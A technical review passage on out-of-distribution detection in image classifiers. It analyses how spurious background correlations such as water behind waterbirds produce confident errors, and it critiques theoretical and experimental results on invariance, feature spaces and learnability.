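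$$\sigma_e\beta > \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\sigma_e\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}} \ge \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

With balanced classes, the second condition always holds. The first holds only if the shortcut separates the classes better than the bird does. In region 1, $\sigma_e\beta$ is 1, so a classifier using only the shortcut misclassifies 15.9% of the photographs. If the birds are hard to tell apart, with $\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ = 0.5, the invariant classifier misclassifies 30.9%, and a classifier using both features misclassifies 13.2%.

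More environments can remove the shortcut. A third region would add a third equation in two unknowns, which usually has no solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when $E > d_e$, and under conditions they describe as mild, linear features with the same optimal classifier in every environment contain no environmental part. They also tested this threshold on synthetic data with three invariant and six environmental dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features alone and 99.8% using the environmental features. With up to six environments, invariant risk minimisation performed about the same as ordinary training, and both did badly when the researchers reversed the link between environmental features and labels. It occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six environments, and with more than six it performed much more like the invariant classifier.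 The optimisation was unstable and needed careful tuning.

For photographs, $d_e$ is presumably large, and few datasets divide their images into that many environments. But the shortcut is a weakness of the shared-classifier criterion, and the data can still contain the information needed to avoid it. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same Gaussian model and gives a method that needs only two environments, provided their environmental variances differ. Within a class, the covariance of the environmental features changes between environments, while that of the invariant features stays the same. The method can therefore identify the environmental directions from the difference between the two covariance matrices. In the example above, it would identify both reeds and open water as environmental.

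Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. In their linear-Gaussian analysis, if the environments shift the environmental features in indistinguishable ways, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. They also construct cases where exhaustive search would find the invariant features from a reasonable number of samples, but no efficient algorithm could if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume.

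### From the shortcut to a confident error

Now give the classifier from Lemma 2 a photograph of a boat. The boat's own features $z_{\text{out}}$ take the place of $z_{\text{inv}}$, and the lake supplies $z_e$ as before. The log-odds become

$$\frac{2\,\mu_{\text{inv}}^{\top}z_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta\,p^{\top}z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Theorem 1 assumes that $z_{\text{out}}$ is orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, which means that the boat looks no more like a waterbird than like a landbird. The first term is then zero, and

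$$P(y=1\mid\Phi_{\text{out}}) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta\,p^{\top}z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The boat has disappeared from the formula. To obtain a chosen confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, set the probability equal to $c$ and solve for the setting:

$$p^{\top}z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}.$$

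Since $p^{\top}z_e$ can take any real value, some setting produces each value of $c$.

Region 1 has $\beta$ = 1 and $\sigma_e$ = 1, and we can let $\eta$ = 0.5. A confidence of 0.99 then requires $p^{\top}z_e = \tfrac12\ln 99 \approx 2.30$. In the settings where waterbirds appear, $p^{\top}z_e$ has mean $\sigma_e^2\beta$ = 1 and standard deviation 1, so the required value is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If boats appear in the same settings as waterbirds, about 10% of the boats will get a confidence of at least 0.99.

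| Confidence in "waterbird" | Required $p^{\top}z_e$ | Share of boats in waterbird settings that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 0.7% |

A classifier that used only the invariant features would assign all these boats a probability of 0.5. In Ming and colleagues' diagram of this case, the OOD inputs lie exactly on the decision boundary. With two classes, 0.5 is the lowest possible maximum softmax probability, so any useful threshold would reject the boats. But the probability is 0.5 only if the classes are balanced. In general it is $\eta$, so if 90% of the training birds were waterbirds, the boats would get 0.9 even though the classifier ignores the lake.

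The shortcut also lowers the confidence of legitimate inputs in unusual settings. Let $\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ be 1, and take a typical waterbird in a typical landbird setting, where $p^{\top}z_e$ = −1. The evidence from the bird and from the setting cancels, so the classifier gives the waterbird class a probability of 0.5. It gives that class a probability of 0.88 for a boat in a typical waterbird setting, so no confidence threshold can accept the bird and reject the boat. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* illustrates the same reversal with a toy dataset.

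Theorem 1 requires much less than Lemma 2 proves. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on a single region would put the weight $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ on the environmental features and make the same mistake. Lemma 2 shows that the natural remedy, training for invariance across environments, can also fail. With too few environments, a classifier can satisfy the invariance criterion perfectly and still rely on the lake.

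### Objects that look partly like a bird

Orthogonality is a strong assumption, because almost any real object will lean slightly towards one class or the other, so the first term in the log-odds won't be zero. A swan-shaped pedal boat, for example, would lean towards "waterbird". If $u = \mu_{\text{inv}}^{\top}z_{\text{out}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ is the object's contribution, and $\eta$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 1 and $\sigma_e$ = 1 as before, the probability of "waterbird" is $\sigma(2u + 2p^{\top}z_e)$.

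| Object's contribution $u$ | Probability of "waterbird" from the object alone | $p^{\top}z_e$ needed for 0.99 | Share of waterbird settings that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 3.30 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | 0 | 84% |

When an object's own features favor "waterbird", less evidence from the lake is enough to make the classifier highly confident. In the last row, a classifier that ignored the scenery would still be 99% confident, so removing the environmental features removes only one source of false confidence. In the first row, the object and the lake favor different classes, and the familiar setting lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.88 for "landbird", based on the object alone, to 0.5 at $p^{\top}z_e$ = 1.

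Ming and colleagues remark that the theorem also holds more generally, when $z_{\text{out}}$ is a random vector independent of the label and of the environmental features. Its density is then the same for both classes and cancels in Bayes' rule. This is correct for the posterior probability if such objects occur equally often under both labels. But the classifier applies the weights it learned from birds to any object it receives, so its output still contains $u$, which varies from object to object. If $u$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the objects look like neither class on average, yet the classifier reaches 0.99 confidence in "waterbird" in 18% of waterbird settings, compared with 10% under orthogonality.

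### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 proves that confident errors exist, but not how common they are. The 10% in the example comes from the chosen numbers and the assumption that boats appear in the same settings as waterbirds. The theorem also doesn't include a detection threshold, which depends on the birds' scores. Suppose a detector uses the maximum softmax probability in region 1, and all boats satisfy the orthogonality assumption.

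| Separation of the birds, $\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ | Threshold that accepts 95% of birds | Boats accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 93.7% |

The boats and their confidences are identical in both rows. When the birds are hard to tell apart, many of them get a low confidence too, and the threshold has to drop to accept them. Experiments are needed to measure how often real backgrounds cause such errors.

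The claim about any chosen confidence is also weaker than it sounds, because it relies on log-odds that grow without limit. A confidence of 0.999999 in the example requires $p^{\top}z_e$ = 6.9, which is 5.9 standard deviations above the waterbird mean. Fewer than one waterbird setting in 500 million is that extreme, so it would be odd to call such a lake familiar. For such extreme settings, the theorem resembles a result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018). In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they show that a common type of neural network, which divides its input space into regions and is linear in each, almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from the training data.

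*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that arbitrarily high confidence can't then occur. For networks of the kind that Hein and colleagues studied, the extra class comes to dominate as inputs move away from the training data. An image of an ordinary lake is not far from the training data, so this guarantee does little to prevent the classifier from labeling it a boat with 0.9 or 0.99 confidence. The part of Theorem 1 that matters for detection concerns these moderate values.

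The theorem applies to confidence but not to feature distances. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement* explains that a softmax score estimates $p(y \mid x)$, which class is more likely given the input, whereas a distance to the class means approximates $p(x \mid y)$, how typical the input is of a class. A distance can therefore flag an input that is far from both classes, which is why Lee and colleagues used features.

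The Gaussian model shows both the advantage and its limits. Suppose there are three invariant features, with $\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ = 2, and a setting with $p^{\top}z_e$ = 2. The table compares a boat, whose feature vector is orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ and four standard deviations long, with an empty lake, whose invariant features are all zero. Distances are squared Mahalanobis distances to the waterbird mean.

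| Input and features | Confidence | Distance | Largest accepted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, all four features | 0.98 | 21 | just over 9 |
| Empty lake, all four features | 0.98 | 5 | just over 9 |
| Boat, only the features the classifier uses | 0.98 | 5 | between 5 and 6 |

A softmax detector accepts all three. The Mahalanobis detector rejects the boat in the first row because of its unusual shape, which the classifier's weights ignore, but it accepts the empty lake. In the last row, the network has kept only the shortcut and the one invariant direction that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The features no longer include the boat's unusual shape, so the Mahalanobis distance can't detect it.

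Real networks may discard features in this way. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained on images from a single visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. This training tends to compress the features into the few directions that separate the classes, and the compression was severe in six of their eight datasets. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove that distance scores and logit scores both lose sensitivity when OOD features match ID features in those directions and hardly vary in the others. Their theory covers inputs from new domains, so it applies to boats on familiar lakes only by analogy, but the geometry is the same as in the table.

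Theorem 1 assumes that the network's features are a linear function of $z_{\text{inv}}$ and $z_e$. For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the invariant features when $z_e$ is close to one of the training means, and all the features otherwise. It matches the invariant classifier on nearly all the training data, and so almost perfectly satisfies an invariance objective, but it relies on the scenery in environments that are sufficiently different. This is a serious failure for generalisation. For detection, it reverses the example. A boat orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ in a familiar setting would get a probability of 0.5 with balanced classes, while the same boat in an unfamiliar setting could get a high confidence. A nonlinear network can therefore satisfy the invariance objective almost perfectly without making the error that Theorem 1 describes.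 Which kind of network results from training is an empirical question.

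## What class labels alone cannot tell a detector

A network that learns from class labels needs only the features that separate the classes, whether they belong to the object, such as a bird, or to the background, such as a lake. *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to define which new classes a detector built on such a network can detect.

### Semantic and covariate space

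Suppose that the inputs of class $i$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and unit variance in every direction. Long and colleagues define the semantic space as the span of the differences between class means:

$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\; \mu_2-\mu_3,\; \dots,\; \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}.$$

The rest of the input space is the covariate space. All class means have the same component there, so that component carries no information about the class. With $k$ classes, the semantic space has at most $k-1$ dimensions, so a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds has a single semantic direction.

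Their Theorem 1 compares two groups of inputs with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, such as a known class and a new one. If

$$\text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mu_a) = \text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mu_b),$$

then the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both groups, and any score computed from those outputs has an AUROC of 50%.

The proof covers a linear classifier with a softmax, trained by gradient descent in small steps on the standard classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. It needs two further assumptions. The average predicted probability must be $1/k$ for every class throughout training. And the weight $W_{ij}$ that links feature $j$ to class $i$ must never have the opposite sign to the covariance between that feature and the class's predicted probability. Long and colleagues rotate the axes so that each lies in one of the two spaces. On a covariate axis, the gradient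 of the loss with respect to the weight is

$$\text{Cov}(p_i(x), x_j) + \lambda W_{ij},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Neither term can push the weight away from zero, and the penalty pulls it steadily towards zero, so training removes the covariate features from the output.

The unit variance is also essential. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, and the class means differ only in the first. The optimal classifier then gives the features weights in the ratio 1 to −0.5, because the second feature helps cancel the noise in the first. The classifier would respond to a shift in the second feature, although that feature lies in the covariate space.

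Long and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data with four classes and four features. The class means differed in the two semantic features and agreed in the two covariate features. They tried to distinguish a new class from a known one using the maximum softmax probability, the energy and a score based on gradients. When the new class matched the known one in its semantic features, AUROC stayed at about 51%, even when both covariate features had the opposite sign. When one semantic feature moved halfway towards another class, AUROC rose to between 73% and 80%.

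The test left out feature-based detectors because its inputs already are the features. A Mahalanobis distance would easily have found the larger covariate shifts, where each covariate mean moved by four standard deviations. The corollary that no post-hoc method (one that leaves the trained classifier unchanged) could identify such a class is therefore too broad. The proof covers only scores computed from the classifier's outputs.

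A real network may not preserve the covariate features, however, and Long and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 126 classes of dog. They trained one network to distinguish 100 of these breeds. They trained another on 100 classes, merging the same breeds into a single "dog" class and adding 99 classes that were not dogs. Both networks then had to separate the familiar breeds from the remaining 26.

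| Detector | Trained on separate breeds | Trained on one "dog" class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.2% | 50.8% |
| Energy | 74.9% | 51.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 75.4% | 48.4% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 74.1% | 50.0% |

The last two detectors, which use features, did no better than the others on the network with one "dog" class. The detectors could still detect new objects on that network. The AUROC for new non-dog classes against familiar non-dog classes was 81 to 82% with the first three detectors and 77% with the last.

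The feature distances may have failed because of the compression that Yang, Kar and colleagues describe. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the features of each class shrink to a single point late in training.

It is debatable whether the second network made a mistake. Like the hen shown to the bird classifier, a beagle belongs to a known class if the label is simply "dog". Long and colleagues call this case ambiguous under the existing definition and propose a stricter one. A new class with mean $\mu_o$ counts as "Tractable OOD" if

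$$\lVert \text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mu_o) - \text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mu_i) \rVert^2 \ge \delta \quad \text{for every known class } i.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest shift that a test should require. The definition excludes the beagle when the network has learned only "dog". But it would also exclude a boat that happened to project onto the waterbird mean, even though no reading of "waterbird" includes boats. Tractable OOD describes what a particular classifier can detect, which may be less than its users need.

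### The definition applied to Waterbirds

Long and colleagues don't apply their definition to Waterbirds, but a calculation with hand-coded features can illustrate what would happen if they did. Each image is a pair (shape, background), where shape is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is 1 for water and −1 for land. With balanced classes and correlation $r$, the waterbird mean is $(1, 2r-1)$ and the landbird mean is its negative. A boat on water is $(0, 1)$, because its shape resembles neither bird.

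The projections below are on a scale where the midpoint between the classes is 0% and the waterbird mean is 100%.

| $r$ | Difference between class means | Boat on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | (2, 0.8) | 34% | 52% |
| 0.9 | (2, 1.6) | 49% | 12% |

At $r$ = 0.5, the class means differ only in shape, so the background belongs entirely to the covariate space and the boat projects to the midpoint between the means. At $r$ = 0.9, the semantic direction includes the background, and the boat projects about halfway from that midpoint to the waterbird mean. Above $r$ = 0.75, the boat projects closer to the waterbird mean than a real waterbird on land does.

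The boat also becomes less "tractable". Its squared distance from the nearest class mean in the semantic space falls from 1 at $r$ = 0.5 to 0.43 at $r$ = 0.9. With $\delta$ = 0.5, the same photograph would count as Tractable OOD for the training set with $r$ = 0.5 but not for the one with $r$ = 0.9.

If both classes were Gaussian with these means and unit variance, the classifier trained at $r$ = 0.9 would give "waterbird" a probability of 0.83 for the boat and 0.60 for the waterbird on land. This is a milder version of the confident error in Ming and colleagues' Theorem 1. But in the hand-coded data, shape separates the classes perfectly, so a classifier could use shape alone. The definition depends only on the means, so it still includes the water.

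Long and colleagues place the background in the covariate space for object classification. By their formula, this is correct only if the average background is the same for every class. The formula can also put a useful feature in the covariate space. For example, a third feature could be 1 for a hull and 0 for every bird. The class means don't differ in this feature, so it belongs to the covariate space at every value of $r$, even though it is the clearest sign that the boat belongs to a new class.

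No other formula based on the same statistics would solve the problem. Suppose 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds have a broad, flat bill. Coded as ±1, this feature has the same relationship to the labels as water does at $r$ = 0.9. The bill is part of the bird and the water isn't, but the table of features and labels doesn't include that information. Training statistics can show that a feature predicts the label, but not whether the link is spurious.

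Additional information could show whether the bird or the background defines the class. Photographs from several environments help if the link between water and waterbirds varies among them while the link with flat bills does not, although Rosenfeld and colleagues' shortcut shows that a few environments may not be enough. With annotations of the background, a researcher can directly measure or break its correlation with the class. A description of the class, such as "seabirds and waterfowl", identifies the bird as the relevant object. Causal knowledge can do the same, such as knowing that a duck is still a duck after someone carries it into a forest.

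### Features learned without the labels

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that detection can fail completely when a network is trained by self-supervision instead of on class labels. Self-supervision is one option if class labels encourage a network to use the wrong features. It gives the network another task, such as recognising that two altered images come from the same photograph, and the detector measures distances in the resulting features.

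Their theorem concerns an input made of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The self-supervised task depends only on $x_1$ and the class labels only on $x_2$. The features $z$ must keep all the information that the task needs and minimise

$$I(x_1 x_2;\, z) - \beta\, I(z;\, y_1),$$

where $y_1$ is the task's target and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Under these conditions $I(x_2; z) = 0$. The features contain nothing about the class, so no detector based on them can recognise a new one. Selecting the training images by class doesn't help, because $x_1$ is independent of the class.

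The theorem assumes complete compression, meaning that the network keeps only what its task requires. Real networks may keep more. The independence condition is also strict. At $r$ = 0.5, a self-supervised task that depended only on the scenery would satisfy it, and the features would contain nothing about the birds. At $r$ = 0.9, the scenery and the label are correlated, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the features would encode the label only through the background.

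In their experiments, Yang, Yu and Desell randomly split the classes of a single dataset into 75% ID and 25% OOD. The OOD classes therefore share most of their other features with the ID classes. In the face dataset, for example, both contain the same kinds of faces but with different expressions. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes of food |
|---|---|---|---|
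| Softmax, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, self-supervised features | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The self-supervised features performed close to chance on faces and cars. Labels helped modestly, but the supervised detector still accepted 81 to 89% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. The same self-supervised method did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike.

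CLIPN uses the names of the classes and needs no training on the ID images. The table shows one of its three scores. Its pretraining captions often named the make and model of a car, but "angry" could accompany a picture of a fist, and CLIPN failed on faces. A description of the class can therefore supply what the labels lack if the pretrained model has learned to connect the words with the relevant features.

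*Domain Feature Collapse* proves the mirror image of this theorem for supervised training. Its Theorem 4.2 again assumes independence, here between domain features and class features, and a representation that is sufficient for the labels and fully compressed. If all the training images come from a single domain, such as X-rays, the representation keeps no information about the domain, because knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to choose between diseases.

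The loss affects the detection of unfamiliar surroundings. A supervised network whose ID data were medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the 95% threshold. A detector using distances in pretrained features, without further training, missed 0.9% of inputs from other domains but 79.7% of inputs from new classes within the domain. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the labels missed 38.9% and 61.8%, respectively. The paper therefore recommends using pretrained features to reject images from other domains, then supervised features to detect new classes among the rest.

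Supervised training can thus make a network ignore a background feature or rely on it too much. If every training bird appeared on water, training would not encourage the network to encode water, and it might fail to detect when water is missing. But if only waterbirds appeared on water, training would strongly encourage the network to encode it, and the network might classify a boat on water as a waterbird.

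### What a classifier's score measures

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reject the whole approach of training a classifier on ID classes and expecting its uncertainty or its features to identify everything else, whatever score is used. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, may confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

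The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gives two reasons why feature distances fail. The features may not separate the new inputs from the old, or they may separate them in a few dimensions that the detector can't identify.

To measure the first, the researchers trained a linear "Oracle" on features from both ID and OOD images, which a real detector wouldn't have. With four networks trained on ImageNet, even the Oracle could not fully separate the harder OOD images from ID images. In a smaller experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis AUROC for dogs was 53.7%.

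For the second, they used the OOD data to select the most useful directions before computing the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them reliably in advance.

Scores based on logits also separate some ID and OOD images poorly. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are ID, but the classifier is uncertain about them because more than one label is plausible. The AUROC for these photographs against new classes was only about 60%. Images of stripes belong to no ImageNet class, yet the classifier was about as uncertain about them as about ordinary ID photographs, and detection was no better than chance.

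One of the text experiments is less convincing. The researchers trained a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the model accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is correct under the label definition.

The common remedies do not remove the mismatch:

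- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers. It improved detection on most of the new-class benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by over ten percentage points on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
- An explicit "other" class worked when the test inputs resembled its training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as new but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
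- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, and in a three-class experiment detection became worse with more data.

Larger models help, but on ImageNet against new classes, the largest model tested still had an Oracle error (100% minus AUROC) of just over 5%. The researchers call this error irreducible, but the Oracle is linear, so a more flexible detector might separate some of the remaining images. An error this low also implies that a large pretrained model retains most of the information needed for this benchmark. The hard part in practice is then finding the right directions without OOD examples. The argument that the features are missing applies best to networks that have learned only a few classes.

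The extended version also rejects generative models as a general solution. Like Zhang and Wischik, the researchers argue that detection requires a comparison with a second distribution, so the density $p(x)$ of the ID data is not enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}.$$

The OOD density is unknown, and a better estimate of the ID density need not improve detection. Suppose the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it gives low scores to large negative values as well as large positive ones. A wrong model with its mean far below zero scores smaller values as more likely to be ID, and its AUROC approaches 92.1%. In experiments on ImageNet features, moving a Gaussian model's covariance towards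 the identity matrix made it fit the ID data less well but steadily improved detection.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to the position paper and describes its own results as complementary. The first concerns a flawed benchmark, in which a detector for documents had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos because memos, the supposedly OOD class, were among its training classes. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%. Some apparent detection failures are therefore errors in the test, which a better protocol can remove.

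But Balachandran also found a gap like the one between the Oracle and the ordinary detectors. Across 19 corrected settings, a linear reader with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87 to 100% on signals from perturbed networks, and no detector without those labels matched it. This supports the position paper's claim about choosing directions more than its claim about missing features.

### When ID data are enough

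Researchers in learning theory study whether any algorithm could detect OOD inputs after seeing only ID data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend their 2022 conference paper on this problem. They call detection learnable for a family of ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable with the rules available to it, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

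| Family of distributions | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of ID and OOD distributions | The rules offer more than one way to divide inputs into ID and OOD | Not learnable |
| All pairs that don't overlap | For each input, some rule rejects it; the rules have finite VC dimension; there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule can accept | Not learnable |
| All pairs that don't overlap, with one ID class and finitely many possible inputs | For each input, some rule rejects it; one rule accepts everything | Learnable if and only if the rules include every possible division, except perhaps rejecting everything |
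| Finitely many ID distributions | Inputs lie in a bounded region | Learnable if and only if the compatibility condition holds |

VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but not in OOD detection. Compatibility requires that, for each ID distribution, a single rule be nearly optimal both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

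The first failure comes from overlap between the ID and OOD distributions. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD inputs, but no rule can avoid both kinds of error if the distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on how common OOD inputs are, which a detector can't learn from ID data.

AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, but Fang and colleagues prove similar limits for it. Detection is not learnable across all pairs of distributions if two of the available scores rank some two inputs in opposite orders. Even when the distributions in each pair don't overlap, detection is not learnable if the rankings have finite VC dimension $d$, there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs, and for every input, some score ranks it strictly last. If there are finitely many inputs and each can be ranked strictly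 last, detection is learnable exactly when every pair of distributions has a score that separates it perfectly.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learning, where one sample size is enough for the whole family of distributions, from non-uniform learning, where the algorithm may need more samples for some distributions than for others. All their results below require ID and OOD inputs to have disjoint supports, which roughly means that their possible values don't overlap.

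| Additional assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| The supports are more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart | Possible | Possible if the ID supports have bounded diameter |
| The ID densities, or the OOD densities, are Hölder continuous, which limits how abruptly they change | Possible | Possible if the ID supports have bounded diameter |
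| The ID support is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The ID support is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Possible | Impossible, even with bounded diameter |

The first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The second has a simple algorithm that accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input and accepts more of the ID inputs as the training set grows.

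Familiar surroundings make this condition harder to satisfy. An indoor photograph of a cat differs from a photograph of a bird on a lake in nearly every pixel, so $\tau$ can be large. Two photographs of the same lake, one with a small bird and one without, differ only where the bird is. The algorithm can reject the empty lake only if $\tau$ is smaller than that difference, and it then needs many more photographs to cover the same range of birds. In $d$ dimensions, halving $\tau$ can multiply the number required by about $2^d$.

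Sets of photographs with no images in common can also overlap once a network has reduced them to features. The Gaussian classifier trained at $r$ = 0.9, for example, reduces every input to one number, and the boat on the lake can have the same value as a waterbird. A detector that receives only this number then has the overlap described in Fang and colleagues' first result.

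## Controlled experiments that vary the link between setting and label

Ming and colleagues tested whether real networks accept OOD inputs because of familiar surroundings. They trained ordinary classifiers on three datasets in which environment and label were linked, and gave each one both spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Waterbird, landbird | Grey hair, other hair | Digits 0 and 1 |
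| Environments | Water, land | Male, female | Red, purple, green and pink backgrounds |
| Correlation $r$ | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7, about 0.8 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 |
| Spurious OOD inputs | Scenes of land and water | Bald men | Other digits on the same colours |
| Non-spurious OOD inputs | House numbers, two sets of scenes | House numbers, two sets of scenes | Textures, two sets of scenes |

All three tasks use ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and each result is an average over four runs. Ming and colleagues started from a pretrained network for Waterbirds and CelebA, and trained one from scratch for ColorMNIST.

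The values of $r$ for ColorMNIST look low because each digit is associated with two colours. At $r$ = 0.45, 45% of zeros are on red and 45% on purple, while ones are split the same way between green and pink. A classifier that used only the colour would be right with probability $2r$, or 50%, 70% and 90% for the three values of $r$, which are the same levels as in Waterbirds.

### Birds

The Waterbirds results below use the energy score. The non-spurious figures are averages over the house numbers and the two sets of scenes.

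| $r$ | Spurious FPR95 | Non-spurious FPR95 | Spurious AUROC | Non-spurious AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.2% | 88.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.4% | 81.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.3% | 79.8% | 86.8% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes both kinds of OOD input harder to detect, and that spurious inputs are harder to detect than non-spurious ones at every level of correlation. The averages agree with both claims, but the evidence that correlation affects detection is better for non-spurious inputs.

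As $r$ increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of spurious images that the detector accepts rises by 14.5 percentage points, nearly all of it before $r$ = 0.7. The share of non-spurious images it accepts rises by 32 points. The standard deviations across runs are 12 to 13 points for the spurious images. With only four runs at each level, the 14.5-point increase is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The increases for the three non-spurious sets are between 2.3 and 4.0 standard errors.

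Ming and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect this effect on non-spurious inputs, since a picture of a house number contains neither water nor forest. The threshold may explain it. If waterbirds on land get lower scores as $r$ grows, the threshold has to fall to accept 95% of ID inputs, and more OOD inputs of every kind get through. Between $r$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.7, the non-spurious AUROC hardly changes while FPR95 nearly doubles, which is consistent with a change mainly in the lowest-scoring birds. But Ming and colleagues don't report detection scores for each pairing of bird and background, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

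The gap exists even at $r$ = 0.5, where the background is uninformative about the label, so balancing the backgrounds in the training data would not be enough to make this detector reliable on empty lakes.

The gap at $r$ = 0.5 depends heavily on the metric, however. It is 41 points in FPR95 but only 4 points in AUROC, which is less than one standard deviation of the spurious result. Most of the land and water scenes score below most of the birds but above the lowest-scoring 5% of birds. A user who could tolerate rejecting more birds would detect many of these scenes.

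Classification accuracy gives little warning of any of this. It falls only from 96.9% at $r$ = 0.5 to 94.7% at $r$ = 0.9.

### Digits and hair

The effect of correlation on spurious inputs is clearest in ColorMNIST. These results also use the energy score.

| Task | $r$ | Spurious FPR95 | Non-spurious FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.25 | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.35 | 13.5% | 0.4% |
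| ColorMNIST | 0.45 | 30.5% | 7.6% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.2% | 12.1% |
| CelebA | about 0.8 | 71.3% | 13.9% |

As $r$ rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the share of inputs the detector accepts increases by 25 points for spurious digits and 7 points for non-spurious images. This is the opposite of the Waterbirds pattern. The standard deviations at the two lower values of $r$ are below 2 points, so the increase from 5.4% to 13.5% is unlikely to be chance. The classifier was more than 99.9% accurate at all three levels.

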